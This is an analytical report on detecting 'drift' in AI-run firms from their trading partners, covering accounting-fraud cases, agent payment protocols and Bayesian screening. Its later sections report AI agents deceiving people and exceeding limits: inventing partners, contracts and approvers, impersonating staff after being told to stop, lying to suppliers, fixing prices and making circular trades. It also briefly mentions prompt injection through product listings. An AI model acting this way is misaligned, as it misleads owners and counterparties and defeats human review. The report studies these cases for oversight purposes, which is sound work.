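Outsiders could check the sales of Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, by counting its customers. On January 31, 2020, Muddy Waters circulated an anonymous report by researchers who had hired people to film the traffic in Luckin's stores. The report covered 981 full days of store business and estimated that Luckin had overstated the number of items sold per store by at least 69 percent in the third quarter of 2019. Luckin denied the allegations.

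The misconduct came to light during the annual external audit, according to the SEC's *Luckin Coffee Agrees to Pay $180 Million Penalty to Settle Accounting Fraud* (2020). Luckin announced an internal investigation in April 2020, about two months after the anonymous report. The SEC alleged that Luckin had used related parties in three purchasing schemes to fabricate more than $300 million of retail sales between April 2019 and January 2020. This overstated revenue by about 28 percent for the period ending in June 2019 and 45 percent for the period ending in September, so about 31 percent of the revenue reported for the later period was false (45/145).

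The store counts could show that there were too few customers, but they could not identify the related parties or trace the payments. According to the SEC, employees had inflated expenses by more than $190 million, created a fake operations database and altered bank records. Anyone relying on the company's copies of its records could therefore have found false sales, costs and bank balances that agreed with one another.

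Luckin settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the allegations, and a US court entered the final judgment on February 4, 2021, according to NYU's database of enforcement cases. China's market regulator separately found that companies including Beijing Auto World Consulting Service had helped Luckin, and that the scheme had overstated orders by 123 million. The regulator fined Luckin and more than 40 other firms 61 million yuan ($9.1 million), according to Yicai Global's *Luckin Coffee Booked Millions of Fake Orders Among Other Wrongdoing, Watchdog Says*. Since the regulator could identify and fine these companies, checking only that they existed would probably not have exposed the fraud.

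### Accusations that fail or stay open

Accusers can also be wrong. In July 2018 an anonymous article accused Farmland Partners, an American company that owns farms and rents them out, of inflating its revenue by lending money to related tenants, who returned it as rent. The company's shares fell by more than a third in a day. In June 2021 the author withdrew the accusation and admitted that the article contained false allegations.

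Farmland Partners lent to some farmers who rented its land, so outsiders could see payments in both directions. But a landlord can have good reasons to lend to an independent farmer, such as funding irrigation. The loans alone could not show that the borrowers were related to the company, or that they had used the borrowed money for rent.

Showing that a company's customers were not independent does not prove that every executive took part in a fraud. In the successful case against Sino-Forest, the Ontario commission dismissed the fraud allegation against one executive, Simon Yeung, although it found that he had misled its staff.

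Other accusations remain unresolved because the records that would settle them are private. In the dispute over Builder.ai and VerSe, for example, outsiders cannot see what either company delivered.

Published cases cannot show how often such checks are right, because journalists and regulators mostly publish their successes. Suppose a screening program flags 200 business partners as suspicious, and investigators have time to examine only 20. They find that three are false and 17 are honest, and they publish only the three. Readers see three correct accusations out of three, but the true share of false partners among the 200 could be anywhere from 1.5 to 91.5 percent, depending on how many of the 180 unexamined partners are false. Readers could use the 17 honest partners to narrow that range only if the investigators had chosen the 20 at random and published every result.

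### Warning signs that honest firms share

Some signs recur in fraud investigations, and each of them is also common among honest firms:

- The partner is young. New firms are common, as the Hungarian tax data showed.
- Several companies share an address. Accountants and company-formation agents often let hundreds of clients use their office as an official address.
- The volume looks too large for the staff or premises. A trader can arrange large shipments without touching the goods, as can a software reseller such as V3Gate.
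- The partner refuses to confirm the deal. It may have signed a confidentiality agreement, or see no benefit in answering a stranger's questions.

These signs also tend to occur together. A small trading company founded last year may use an accountant's address, own no warehouse and ignore emails from analysts. All four signs then result from the company being small and new, so counting them as separate pieces of evidence would exaggerate the case against it. The analyst should compare it with other small trading companies of the same age.

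A refusal to answer deserves more weight when it comes from someone whose job is to confirm the fact in question. Wirecard's trustee supposedly held the money and had written letters about it for years, so its silence should have counted for more than an unanswered email to a Hong Kong trader.

None of these cases involved an AI-run company. A legitimate AI-run supplier might be new, have no employees and rent only a mailing address, so it could fail the check on staff and premises even if it delivers everything it sells. For such a supplier, the analyst should put more weight on evidence of delivery, such as a shipping record or confirmation from an independent customer.

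## Identifying dealings with other AI-run entities

A real, independent business partner can still leave most of its decisions to AI. In the production web scenario, automated companies gradually start trading mainly with one another. An outsider watching for this would need to know how much of a firm's business is with other AI-run entities, but ordinary business records rarely show whether a person or an AI system made a decision.

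### Degrees of AI involvement

Suppose the bicycle company orders $10,000 of tires from the rubber company. AI could be involved in several ways:

- AI suggests the purchase. Software compares quotes and recommends the rubber company, and a manager places the order.
- AI executes the purchase under a human limit. The owner lets the purchasing system spend up to $15,000 a month on tires, and the system places the order without asking anyone.
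- AI decides on both sides. The purchasing system places the order, and a sales system at the rubber company sets the price and accepts.

The last two can overlap, because people at both companies may have set limits in advance. *Scaling Agentic AI in Tech Procurement*, a survey report by the consultancy BCG, uses a similar scale for buyers, ranging from AI that only makes recommendations, to AI that needs human approval for significant decisions, to AI that acts alone within set boundaries. The scale does not cover sellers, so an analyst has to classify each side separately.

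Older automation makes it harder to count a firm's dealings with AI-run entities. *Agentic Procurement* (2026), by the investment firm Activant Capital, points out that since the 1990s firms have bought through electronic data interchange, in which computers exchange orders in a fixed format. A program that reorders tires whenever stock falls below 50 follows a rule that a person wrote, so it should not count as AI.

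All of these orders could produce the same invoice, with the same parties, goods, price and date. A contract is no more help in identifying the orders an AI system placed, since a manager may have signed it a year before the system placed any. According to *The Agentic Economy* (2026), showing that a firm has delegated economic decisions to AI requires evidence such as decision rights, audit logs and the means for people to override the system, and firms keep nearly all of that private.

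### How far firms have automated their buying

Official surveys mostly ask whether firms use AI at all. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the largest American one, which about 117,000 businesses answered, roughly 10 percent of those the Census Bureau asked. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 18 percent of firms used AI in at least one business function. Sourcing, which includes finding suppliers, was among the functions where firms used it least. Two-thirds of the firms using AI used it only to help with tasks, not to replace or create any.

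The UK's Office for National Statistics found that the share of businesses with at least ten employees that use AI rose from about 12 percent in September 2023 to 35 percent in June 2026. Only 10 percent of those users said they used it extensively.

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) uses annual reports to measure adoption. It finds that 11 percent of these companies had integrated AI deeply into their business processes in 2025, and that another 10 percent used it to produce goods or deliver services. An analyst could apply this method to a listed supplier. But high adoption would not show that the supplier is AI-run, because a company can build AI into its products and still have people choose its suppliers.

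Surveys that ask about buying are smaller and come from firms that sell advice or software. The research company Gartner (2026) surveyed 140 senior supply-chain leaders in November 2025 and found that only 17 percent of their organizations were pursuing an immediate, transformational redesign of their processes. BCG surveyed more than 200 corporate technology buyers. A clear majority of their companies kept a human in control, and 71 percent of the buyers named trust in autonomous decisions as a barrier.

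Zycus, which sells procurement software, describes a survey of 240 procurement leaders in which 82 percent were open to AI agents negotiating purchases for them and 6 percent already had agents doing so. In *Agentic AI Helps Automate Work, Cut Costs in Procurement*, SAP, also a vendor, quotes an analyst who says adoption is in its early days and highest in paying suppliers' bills. An AI system that pays a bill after a person has chosen the supplier does not change whom the company deals with.

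None of these surveys measures how often AI decides on both sides of a deal. If 6 percent of buyers and 6 percent of sellers used negotiating agents and paired up at random, only 0.36 percent of pairs would have an agent on both sides. The true figure could be higher, because automated firms may seek each other out and adoption has probably grown since these surveys.

### Markers and who can see them

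Some new payment systems record that an AI agent took part. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) divides an agent's purchase into four stages: intent, authorization, payment and fulfillment. The protocols, shared rules for making these purchases, leave different evidence at different stages.

The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, records authorization mainly in mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what the user has allowed. Google created AP2 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for logging in and proving identity. Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, says a mandate starts "open", with limits such as a budget, and becomes "closed" once it applies to a particular purchase. The bicycle company's owner might sign an open mandate for up to $15,000 of tires, and the agent would later close it for an order of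 $10,000. According to *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, a payment mandate for one checkout fails verification if used for another.

AP2 also distinguishes purchases that a person approves on the spot from those an agent makes later under instructions. This is close to the difference between a purchase an agent suggests and one it executes under a limit. PayPal says the payment mandate shows card issuers and payment networks whether an agent was involved and whether a human was present. But the mandate covers only the buyer's decision, and no public copy exists.

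Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, helps merchants identify AI agents. The agent signs its request to the merchant's server, and the merchant checks the signature, according to Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications*. Visa has to approve an agent before it receives a signing key, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. A missing signature is therefore weak evidence that no agent was involved, because the agent may never have enrolled.

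| Marker | Who can see it | Is it voluntary? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 mandate | Companies handling the payment | Yes, but required for purchases through AP2 | Covers only the buyer's side |
| Visa agent signature | The merchant | Yes | Covers only agents that Visa has approved |
| Entry in a public agent registry | Anyone | Yes | Many entries have no working agent behind them |
| x402 payment | Anyone | Yes, but using x402 leaves a public record | Shows digital wallets instead of company names |
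| A supplier's statement that it is AI-run | Anyone the supplier tells | Usually | The supplier can exaggerate or stay silent |
| Machine-regular timing | Anyone with dated records of individual orders | No declaration involved, but a company can vary its timing | Simple scheduled software is regular too |

The industry has not settled on a single marker. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced a working group on how agents should prove their identity. Its work on related payment standards draws on contributions from Google and Mastercard.

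Public registries look more promising for outsiders because anyone can read them. The best-studied registry uses a standard called ERC-8004, which lets people register and review agents on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Each entry can name the digital wallet that receives the agent's payments. An analyst who sees a payment to that wallet can link it to the registered agent, and may then be able to find the company behind the agent.

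*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 170,000 ERC-8004 registrations on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026. Only 3 percent of those on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base had a valid description file with at least one address for the agent's services, or roughly 12,000 agents in total. On Ethereum, 446 bulk transactions created nearly half of the registrations, so the number of entries greatly overstates the number of working agents.

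The reviews are also weak evidence, so a registry entry is only a lead. Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59 and 91 percent of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as probably belonging to groups of fake identities. The median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation was less than six cents.

### Payments that anyone can count

The x402 protocol gives outsiders their best view of automated payments. A program might request a weather forecast from a website and receive the code 402, "Payment Required", along with a price. The program then signs an authorization to transfer a stablecoin, in this case a digital token designed to hold a value of one dollar. A company called a facilitator submits the authorization to a blockchain and pays the transaction fee, and the website sends the forecast.

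In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined x402 payments on the Base network from September 17, 2025 to June 23, 2026. The payments carry no x402 label, so the researchers counted transfers that used the right kind of authorization and came through one of 30 known facilitators. They found 136,708,672 payments worth $44,121,384, an average of about 32 cents each. Without the facilitator requirement, the total would have been $772 million.

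Headlines about agents' purchases often rely on the number of payments, which is very easy to inflate. The facilitator pays the fees, and services with many payments appear higher in public rankings. Ling and colleagues estimate that the fees for all 136.7 million payments came to only about $356,000. Daily payments fell sharply when the largest facilitator began charging on January 1, 2026, although some of the busiest groups of wallets also shut down that month.

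### Whether the money leaves the cluster

Investigators of fake trading usually look for automatic behavior, such as payments at regular intervals or in identical amounts, and for many accounts funded from the same source. These signs lose most of their value when honest users are also machines. An honest agent might buy a price update every minute for a tenth of a cent, day and night. A company that manages wallets for thousands of customers' agents might fund them all from one account.

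Ling and colleagues therefore asked whether money reached anyone outside the payer's own group of wallets. They first grouped wallets that shared a funder dealing almost only with that group, or whose addresses had a pattern too unusual to be chance. They excluded exchanges and similar services from this step because a shared exchange would link unrelated customers. Then they traced the money from the funder to the payers, to the recipient, and onward.

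An honest seller has no ordinary reason to send its takings back to whoever funded its customers, so money that takes this route suggests a round trip. Ling and colleagues sorted the payments into three categories:

| Category | What the records show | Share of payments | Value | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | A wallet paid itself, or all the money stayed in a closed cluster | 21.2% | $23.9 million | 54.1% |
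| Internal | Payer and recipient were in one linked cluster, but some money left it | 63.8% | $7.4 million | 16.8% |
| Unattributed | The recipient was outside the payer's cluster, or the payer had no known cluster | 15.0% | $12.8 million | 29.1% |

Three wallets made about 27 million of the fictitious payments, almost all to themselves, and all three stopped within two seconds of each other on November 28, 2025. In the largest internal cluster, a funder put $40 or $50 into each of 337 wallets. Those wallets made 31.6 million payments to one recipient, which returned 98 percent of the money to the funder. Ling and colleagues did not call this cluster fictitious, because a little money left it.

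Some internal payments may be legitimate. A platform that holds its customers' money could be recording real purchases this way, much as a payment company moves money between its own accounts. When Ling and colleagues counted as legitimate every internal cluster with only one piece of evidence against it, the combined share of fictitious and internal payments fell from 85 to 72 percent.

Timing still helped a little. For each payer, Ling and colleagues measured how much activity varied with the time of day, with zero meaning a constant rate around the clock. The median was 0.79 for payers who bought from advertised services, 0.12 for those in internal clusters and 0.08 for those making fictitious payments. The customers of advertised services apparently followed a human day-night rhythm, perhaps because people were giving the agents their tasks. But an honest agent on a fixed schedule would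 also score close to zero, so a flat pattern doesn't prove that a payer is fake. It also doesn't distinguish an AI system from a simple script.

Ling and colleagues could only estimate the value of independent trade as between $187,861 and $20.3 million. The lower figure covers unattributed payments that reached a service listed in a public catalog, while the upper figure includes everything they could not prove fictitious. The range is so wide because most of the unattributed money went to recipients that nobody could name. Some of these may be real services that are not listed in the catalog.

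Ling and colleagues acknowledge that finding no link between a payer and a listed service does not prove that they are unrelated, so the true value could be even smaller than the lower figure. Neither figure measures trade between AI-run entities, because the blockchain does not record whether an AI system chose the purchase, and the seller may be an ordinary company whose staff set the price. These records are also nearly useless for mapping physical supply chains, since a firm is unlikely to buy goods such as bicycle frames in 32-cent payments.

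### Measuring the share of spending

An analyst could summarize a firm's exposure as the share of its spending that goes to AI-run entities. Measuring by value is better than counting payments, because in a count, thousands of tiny data purchases would outweigh one $100,000 order of frames. If the firm spends T in total, with A going to partners known to be AI-run and U to partners of unknown status, the share is between A/T and (A + U)/T.

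Suppose a manufacturer pays its suppliers $10 million in a year, with $1 million going to suppliers known to be AI-run, $6 million to suppliers known not to be, and $3 million to suppliers whose status is unknown. The lower bound on the share of spending that goes to AI-run suppliers is 1/10, or 10 percent, and the upper bound is (1 + 3)/10, or 40 percent. The unknown $3 million has to include money that went to suppliers the analyst never found.

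The share of spending that went to AI-run suppliers can't be reliably narrowed from a range to one number. AI-run suppliers received 14 percent of the spending on suppliers of known status ($1 million of $7 million), but those suppliers are not a random sample. Some AI-run companies advertise the fact and others hide it, so the rate among the unknown suppliers could be much higher or lower. The Census figure of 18 percent would be a worse estimate, because it counts firms that use AI for anything at all.

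The bounds also depend on how the analyst classified the known suppliers. If half of the $1 million classified as AI-run rests only on registry entries, that half belongs with the unknowns, and the lower bound falls from 10 to 5 percent. Evidence that a supplier is not AI-run can go out of date. If $2 million of the $6 million classified as not AI-run went to suppliers that may have automated their sales since the analyst last checked, the upper bound rises from 40 to 60 percent.

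Comparing two years is harder still:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Known to be AI-run | $1 million | $2 million |
| Known not to be | $6 million | $6 million |
| Unknown | $3 million | $2 million |
| Lower bound | 10% | 20% |
| Upper bound | 40% | 40% |

The known amount has doubled, but the true share could have risen by as much as 30 points (from 10 to 40 percent) or fallen by as much as 20 (from 40 to 20 percent). A supplier that received $1 million in both years may have been AI-run all along and only announced it in the second. In that case the known amount rose without any change by the manufacturer. The bounds alone prove a rise only if the new lower bound is above the old upper bound, which would require more than $4 million of known AI-run spending in year 2.

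The quickest way to narrow the range is to investigate the largest supplier whose status is unknown. If one company received $2 million of the $3 million paid to such suppliers in year 1, finding out its status would change the range to either 10–20 percent or 30–40 percent. For most private firms, however, an outsider does not know total spending or the amount paid to each supplier, so they cannot calculate the share. The measure would be more practical for an auditor or regulator who could ask for a list of payments.

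### What a rising share might mean

The argument for treating a rise in dealings with other AI-run entities as a sign of drift is that fewer people can notice a problem or object to it. A sales clerk who receives an odd order, such as 3,000 rubber gloves for a small café, may phone the customer to check, whereas an AI sales system might just accept it. Outsiders would also lose sources, because a deal between two AI systems might leave nobody to come forward. The allegations against Wirecard and Builder.ai drew on internal documents or on people who knew about the deals.

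Signed mandates would not replace these people. In *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce*, Sfiris (2026) notes that a buyer can authorize a spending limit even when a specific cart is invalid. Sfiris also cites experiments in which malicious text in product listings manipulated shopping agents of the kind AP2 supports. Such a purchase could carry a genuine signature even though the owner would have rejected it.

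This argument shows that drift would be harder to catch among automated partners, but it is not evidence that drift has happened. People are also an imperfect safeguard, since employees on both sides helped arrange the energy companies' round trips.

The case against reading a rising share as a sign of lost control is that ordinary AI adoption raises the share everywhere. A firm that kept the same suppliers and orders would still see its share rise as those suppliers automated their sales. Well-run firms may also be among the first to automate. In a separate survey, Gartner (2026) found that supply-chain organizations that had exceeded expectations used agentic AI significantly more than others, including in procurement. The survey does not show that AI caused their success, but it gives no reason to treat automated buying as a symptom of lost control.

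An analyst can partly separate these explanations by tracing where the increase came from. Suppose better records show that the manufacturer's spending on AI-run suppliers rose from $1 million to $2.5 million while its total spending stayed at $10 million, so their share rose by 15 percentage points. If $1.2 million of the increase went to existing suppliers that had automated their own sales, 12 of those points reflect the suppliers' decisions. The other 3 points reflect the manufacturer's choice to move $300,000 to AI-run suppliers. If similar manufacturers moved about as much that year, that choice is unremarkable. If they moved almost nothing, the analyst should find out what the new suppliers offered and whether the owners knew about the switch.

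## Telling drift from ordinary business change

A manufacturer that moves $300,000 to AI-run suppliers while its competitors change nothing is unusual, but it has not necessarily drifted. A shift in a firm's partners is evidence of drift only to the extent that it is more likely under drift than under the alternatives, which are ordinary business change, automation that the owners approved, and fraud by a person.

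Bayes' rule turns this into arithmetic. In its odds form, it is:

P(drift | sign) / P(no drift | sign) = [P(drift) / P(no drift)] × [P(sign | drift) / P(sign | no drift)]

The vertical bar means "given". The first fraction on the right is the odds of drift before anyone saw the sign, which come from the base rate. The second fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the share of drifted firms that show the sign divided by the share of all other firms that show it. If a new intermediary is equally common in both groups, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. If it is 16 times as common among drifted firms, the odds become 16 times as high.

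A sign can distinguish drift from one alternative but not from another. Suppose payments to a company that delivers nothing are rare in honest firms, but equally likely under drift and fraud. Finding such payments should raise suspicion of both. If fraud was four times as likely as drift before the finding, it still is afterwards.

Approved automation can also produce large shifts. Walmart uses AI agents from Pactum for small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and similar services negotiate for Boeing, BP and other large buyers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026). If such a system replaced hundreds of suppliers in a year, it might be doing what managers bought it to do.

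### Explanations for each shift

The innocent causes in this table are judgments, not measured frequencies.

| Shift | Commonest innocent cause | Record that would separate the explanations | Can outsiders get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster turnover | A shock or reporting change that affects the whole industry | Turnover at similar firms in the same year, and the firm's own purchasing rules | The first often, the second no |
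| New intermediary | Credit, small orders or a tariff | The intermediary's owners, its invoices and shipping records for both legs | Owners and shipments sometimes, invoices no |
| More redaction | A wish to hide suppliers from competitors | Internal messages about why the firm asked for confidentiality | No |
| New cycle | Honest two-way trade or vendor financing | Proof that each side delivered something the other used | Rarely |
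| Unverifiable partner | The partner is small and new | Registry entry, delivery records and bank confirmation | Registry usually, delivery sometimes, bank no |
| More automated partners | Existing suppliers automated their own sales | A list of payments, and the date each supplier automated | Rarely |

Fraud by a person can come with convincing paperwork. ICAEW's *Brewdog case shines light on procurement fraud* describes a sales agent who gave the brewer signed purchase orders for deals that turned out not to exist. Her results looked so good that colleagues let her work alone, as she insisted.

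### How AI shopkeepers chose and invented partners

Claudius, the agent that ran the shop in Anthropic's office, was good at finding suppliers. When someone asked for Dutch chocolate milk, it quickly found two sellers of Dutch products. But it also made up dealings with partners. According to Anthropic, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent person named Sarah at Andon Labs. It also claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. For a time it also told customers to send payments to an account it had invented.

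If Claudius had carried out its threat, an outsider would have seen an ordinary change of service provider, even though the cause would have been Claudius's false belief that a conversation had taken place.

Mona, the AI agent that runs the Stockholm café, negotiated its own supplier contracts but missed deadlines with its main wholesaler five times and made expensive emergency orders through a grocery delivery service, as PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports. It also placed ten orders with one supplier of disposables in 48 hours, wasting $106 on delivery fees. Someone who saw only the invoices might conclude that the café had adopted the delivery service as a new intermediary and the disposables company as a favorite supplier, although both patterns came from Mona's poor organization.

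Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real vending machines with total sales of just over $14,000. The agents running the machines tended to favor whoever was talking to them. One agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. Another created its own board of directors and appointed a trusted customer as chairman.

People stopped some of the worst deals. Pranksters copied an Andon Labs employee's profile and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each, but a person had to make the final purchase, so the order was never placed. A human reviewer blocked an agent's email asking MIT to license algorithms to the vending business. Outside records would not have shown either attempt, because they contain only the deals that get past a company's checks.

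### Deception and collusion in simulations

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, in which an AI agent manages a simulated vending-machine business. In the second version, the business runs for a year and some suppliers are adversarial, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version, several AI-run businesses sell at the same location.

The next table compares four of Anthropic's models. The row on Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Futurism and Claude World, and the row on Opus 5 comes from TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. The other two rows come from Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* and *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

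| Model | Dealings with suppliers | Dealings with competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Won a 40 percent price cut by falsely telling a supplier that it bought from nobody else | Organized a price-fixing cartel |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Fell for scam suppliers, though Andon Labs found no deception by the model | Formed cartels in 4 of 12 runs of other simulations |
| Claude Fable 5 | Invented a lower quote from a rival distributor | Formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of those simulations, and in another case planned to make a competitor its dependent wholesale customer |
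| Claude Opus 5 | Invented quotes from rival suppliers | Proposed or joined price-fixing schemes, then broke 11 truces |

The results differ a lot between models from the same company, so a rate measured for one model may not apply to its successor. The samples are also small. With 12 runs each, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 9 versus 4 about 10 percent of the time.

A counterparty map would not show most of this conduct. Companies can fix prices without buying anything from each other, and a false quote changes the price a firm pays while its suppliers stay the same. Only the plan to supply a competitor would have created a new link.

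*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), a simulation from the Japanese startup Sakana AI and KPMG's audit firm in Japan, produced visible changes in the network. AI agents ran two coffee farms, two roasters and two retailers. In 24 runs in which the agents only had to maximize profit, the model under test never traded with the rival roaster or sent it a message.

The researchers then told both roasters to reach $20,000 of revenue in 30 days or be replaced. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran one roaster, and four models took turns running the other. In one run, the roasters sold each other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price, and each booked $30,000 of revenue. In other tests, the target was $8,000 of profit. The table shows how many runs contained a circular trade at an inflated price.

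| Model running the rival roaster | Revenue target | Profit target | Profit target, with unsold stock revalued at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Revaluation made the scheme less attractive because overpriced coffee no longer counted as a valuable asset on the books. Adding one sentence to the instructions, either a warning about an audit or a ban on fraud, removed the inflated trades.

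Whether these trades count as drift is debatable. Under its instructions, only revenue mattered and the agent could choose its own method. A real board that gave such an order might be horrified by the result, which would make it drift, or might have wanted exactly that. The experiment measured how often a harsh target led to false sales, not how often drift leads to them.

### How far small trials bear on large firms

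These experiments show that AI systems can invent partners, mislead suppliers and arrange circular trades without being told to, but they give little idea of how often this would happen in a large company. The shop in San Francisco started with $100,000 and had $60,000 left after five months, according to SFGATE reporting quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). A large firm has purchasing staff, auditors and long contracts, which might catch mistakes that a shop would miss, but it also has far more transactions in which to hide them.

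Customers at Anthropic and other technology companies tried to trick the vending agents, often several times a day. Ordinary customers would probably do this less often, although professional fraudsters might be better at it.

Simulations have other limits. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) points out that similar economic studies often involve just two agents and fixed rules for how they interact. A model may also behave worse when it recognizes a simulation. For example, Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were not real.

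Better data may come from real businesses. Lichtenberg describes how Andon Labs went from one vending machine to shops and cafés in about a year. In September 2026 the company opened a waitlist for Pion, the platform it uses to run them, so that other people can hand their businesses to AI agents.

None of these experiments yet supplies the probabilities that Bayes' rule needs. Estimating them would require sorting firms into drifted and undrifted groups and counting the signs in each group's outside records. Incident reports may not help much either. OECD's *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026), for example, is about staff welfare and inefficient operations, not suppliers. Analysts therefore have to assume the likelihoods under drift.

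### An example with 10,000 firms

Suppose 10 of 10,000 firms have drifted. One sign, such as a new intermediary, appears in 80 percent of the drifted firms and 5 percent of the others. A second sign, such as a partner nobody can verify, appears in 50 percent of the drifted firms and 2 percent of the others. Suppose also that the two signs occur independently within each group. These figures are invented.

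| Firms | Drifted | Not drifted | Share that have drifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |
| With the first sign | 8 | About 500 | 1.6% |
| With both signs | 4 | About 10 | 29% |

The odds form gives the same answers. The starting odds are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. The first likelihood ratio is 80/5 = 16, which raises the odds to 16 to 999. The second is 50/2 = 25, which raises them to 400 to 999. That is a probability of 400/1,399, or about 29 percent.

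The first sign catches 80 percent of drifted firms and rarely appears in others. Yet more than 98 percent of the firms it flags have not drifted, because drifted firms are so rare. The second sign cuts the list from about 508 firms to 14, few enough for an investigator to examine one by one, but the shorter list leaves out six of the ten drifted firms.

The result depends heavily on the base rate. If one firm in 10,000 had drifted, a firm with both signs would have about a 4 percent chance of being that firm. If 100 in 10,000 had drifted, a firm with both signs would have an 80 percent chance of being one of them. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth for AI-run firms, so telling a company that its chance of having drifted is 29 percent would be misleading.

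### Signs that share a cause

Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if the signs are independent within each group, but one event can easily cause both. For example, a new tariff might lead an honest importer to buy through a trader that opened last month and has no website. The importer would then show both signs, a new intermediary and an unverifiable partner.

The next table keeps everything else the same but lets the second sign become more common among undrifted firms that already have the first.

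| Undrifted firms with the first sign that also have the second | Drifted firms with both | Undrifted firms with both | Share that have drifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent) | 4 | 10 | 29% |
| 10% | 4 | 50 | 7% |
| 40% | 4 | 200 | 2% |

At 40 percent, all 200 undrifted firms with the second sign also have the first, so the second sign adds almost nothing to the 1.6 percent from the first.

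Fraud has the same effect on a smaller scale. Suppose 10 of the undrifted firms have dishonest managers and show each sign as often as drifted firms do. About four of them would show both signs, as would about 10 honest, undrifted firms. The chance that a firm with both signs had drifted would fall to 22 percent, the same as the chance that its managers were dishonest.

Signs can also share a cause within drifted firms, which makes seeing both stronger evidence. In one CoffeeBench run, a roaster bought a kilogram of coffee for $12,000 in a circular trade. It later refused orders from both retailers because filling them would have used up the expensive coffee. An outsider could have seen both a new cycle and falling sales to real customers. If all five drifted firms with the second sign also had the first, and the signs stayed independent among the other firms, the 29 percent would rise to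 33 percent.

### A monitoring procedure

An outsider who wants to watch a firm for drift could proceed as follows:

1. Before looking at new data, write down which signs count, what the baseline is, and how large a change must be to matter. Someone who tests six independent signs, each with a 5 percent false-alarm rate, will find at least one in 26 percent of firms that have not drifted.
2. Compare the firm with similar firms in the same period. Some of them should be run by people or use a different AI model. Anthropic warned that agents built on similar models may go wrong for similar reasons, so if all the comparison firms used the same model, drift could look like an industry trend.
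3. Rule out data errors, such as a misspelled name, an expired redaction or a new reporting threshold.
4. Look for the record that would separate the remaining explanations. If it is private, look for a second sign that the same event would be unlikely to cause.
5. Ask the company which human approved the change, when they did so, and what they knew about the new partner.

The thresholds can be simple. For the bicycle company, an analyst might decide in January to investigate if a company less than two years old receives more than a fifth of the year's recorded frame shipments. If that happens and competitors have not made a similar change, the analyst would check whether the new name belongs to the old factory, then look up its owners and write to the bicycle company.

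A refusal to reply to an outsider would be weak evidence. The last step is much more useful to a regulator or auditor, who could demand the approval itself.

### When approval is only a formality

A named approver may have signed off on a change without understanding it. The SFGATE reporter who visited the San Francisco shop wrote that Luna still needed people to "rubber stamp" its decisions. Such an approval does not show that the owner would have accepted the decision knowing the facts.

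Having a second AI system approve decisions may be no better. Anthropic gave Claudius an AI "chief executive", Seymour Cash, which had to approve financial decisions. Seymour Cash granted requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). The two agents used the same underlying model and shared many blind spots. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law banned such deals.

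The approver may not exist. When an Andon Labs employee asked one vending agent who made sure its prices were fair, the agent described a four-person pricing team in which at least two members reviewed every change. When asked for their names, it made up four. PYMNTS reports that Mona wrote to Stockholm's alcohol licensing department in the name of an Andon Labs employee and, after being told to stop, did so again in a colleague's name. An investigator should therefore speak to the approver directly, using contact details that did not come from the AI system.

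A reliable system would deserve a high approval rate, so the rate alone is not a good test of human review. It is more useful to know what the reviewer saw and how long they spent on it. Someone who approved 400 orders in an hour had an average of nine seconds for each. An auditor could also submit an order that the owner would clearly reject and see whether the reviewer stops it. Outsiders can do none of this, so they have to treat an approval as an unverified claim by the company.

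### When a drifted firm keeps its old partners

A firm can drift without changing whom it deals with, for example by overpaying a familiar supplier or fixing prices with a competitor. A stable network is therefore more reassuring the more often drift changes a firm's partners. With the invented figures, one drifted firm and about 9,300 others would show neither sign, so a firm with neither would have roughly a 0.01 percent chance of having drifted, down from 0.1 percent. But if the two signs appeared in only 10 and 5 percent of drifted firms, the chance would fall only to 0.09 percent. Nobody has measured which is more realistic, so an unchanged list of partners should not be taken to show that a firm hasn't drifted.

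Tracking the value of each link, as well as whether it exists, would catch some of these cases. If a customer doubles its payments to an old supplier, the change may show up in government contract data or the supplier's annual report, but prices and quantities are private for most deals.

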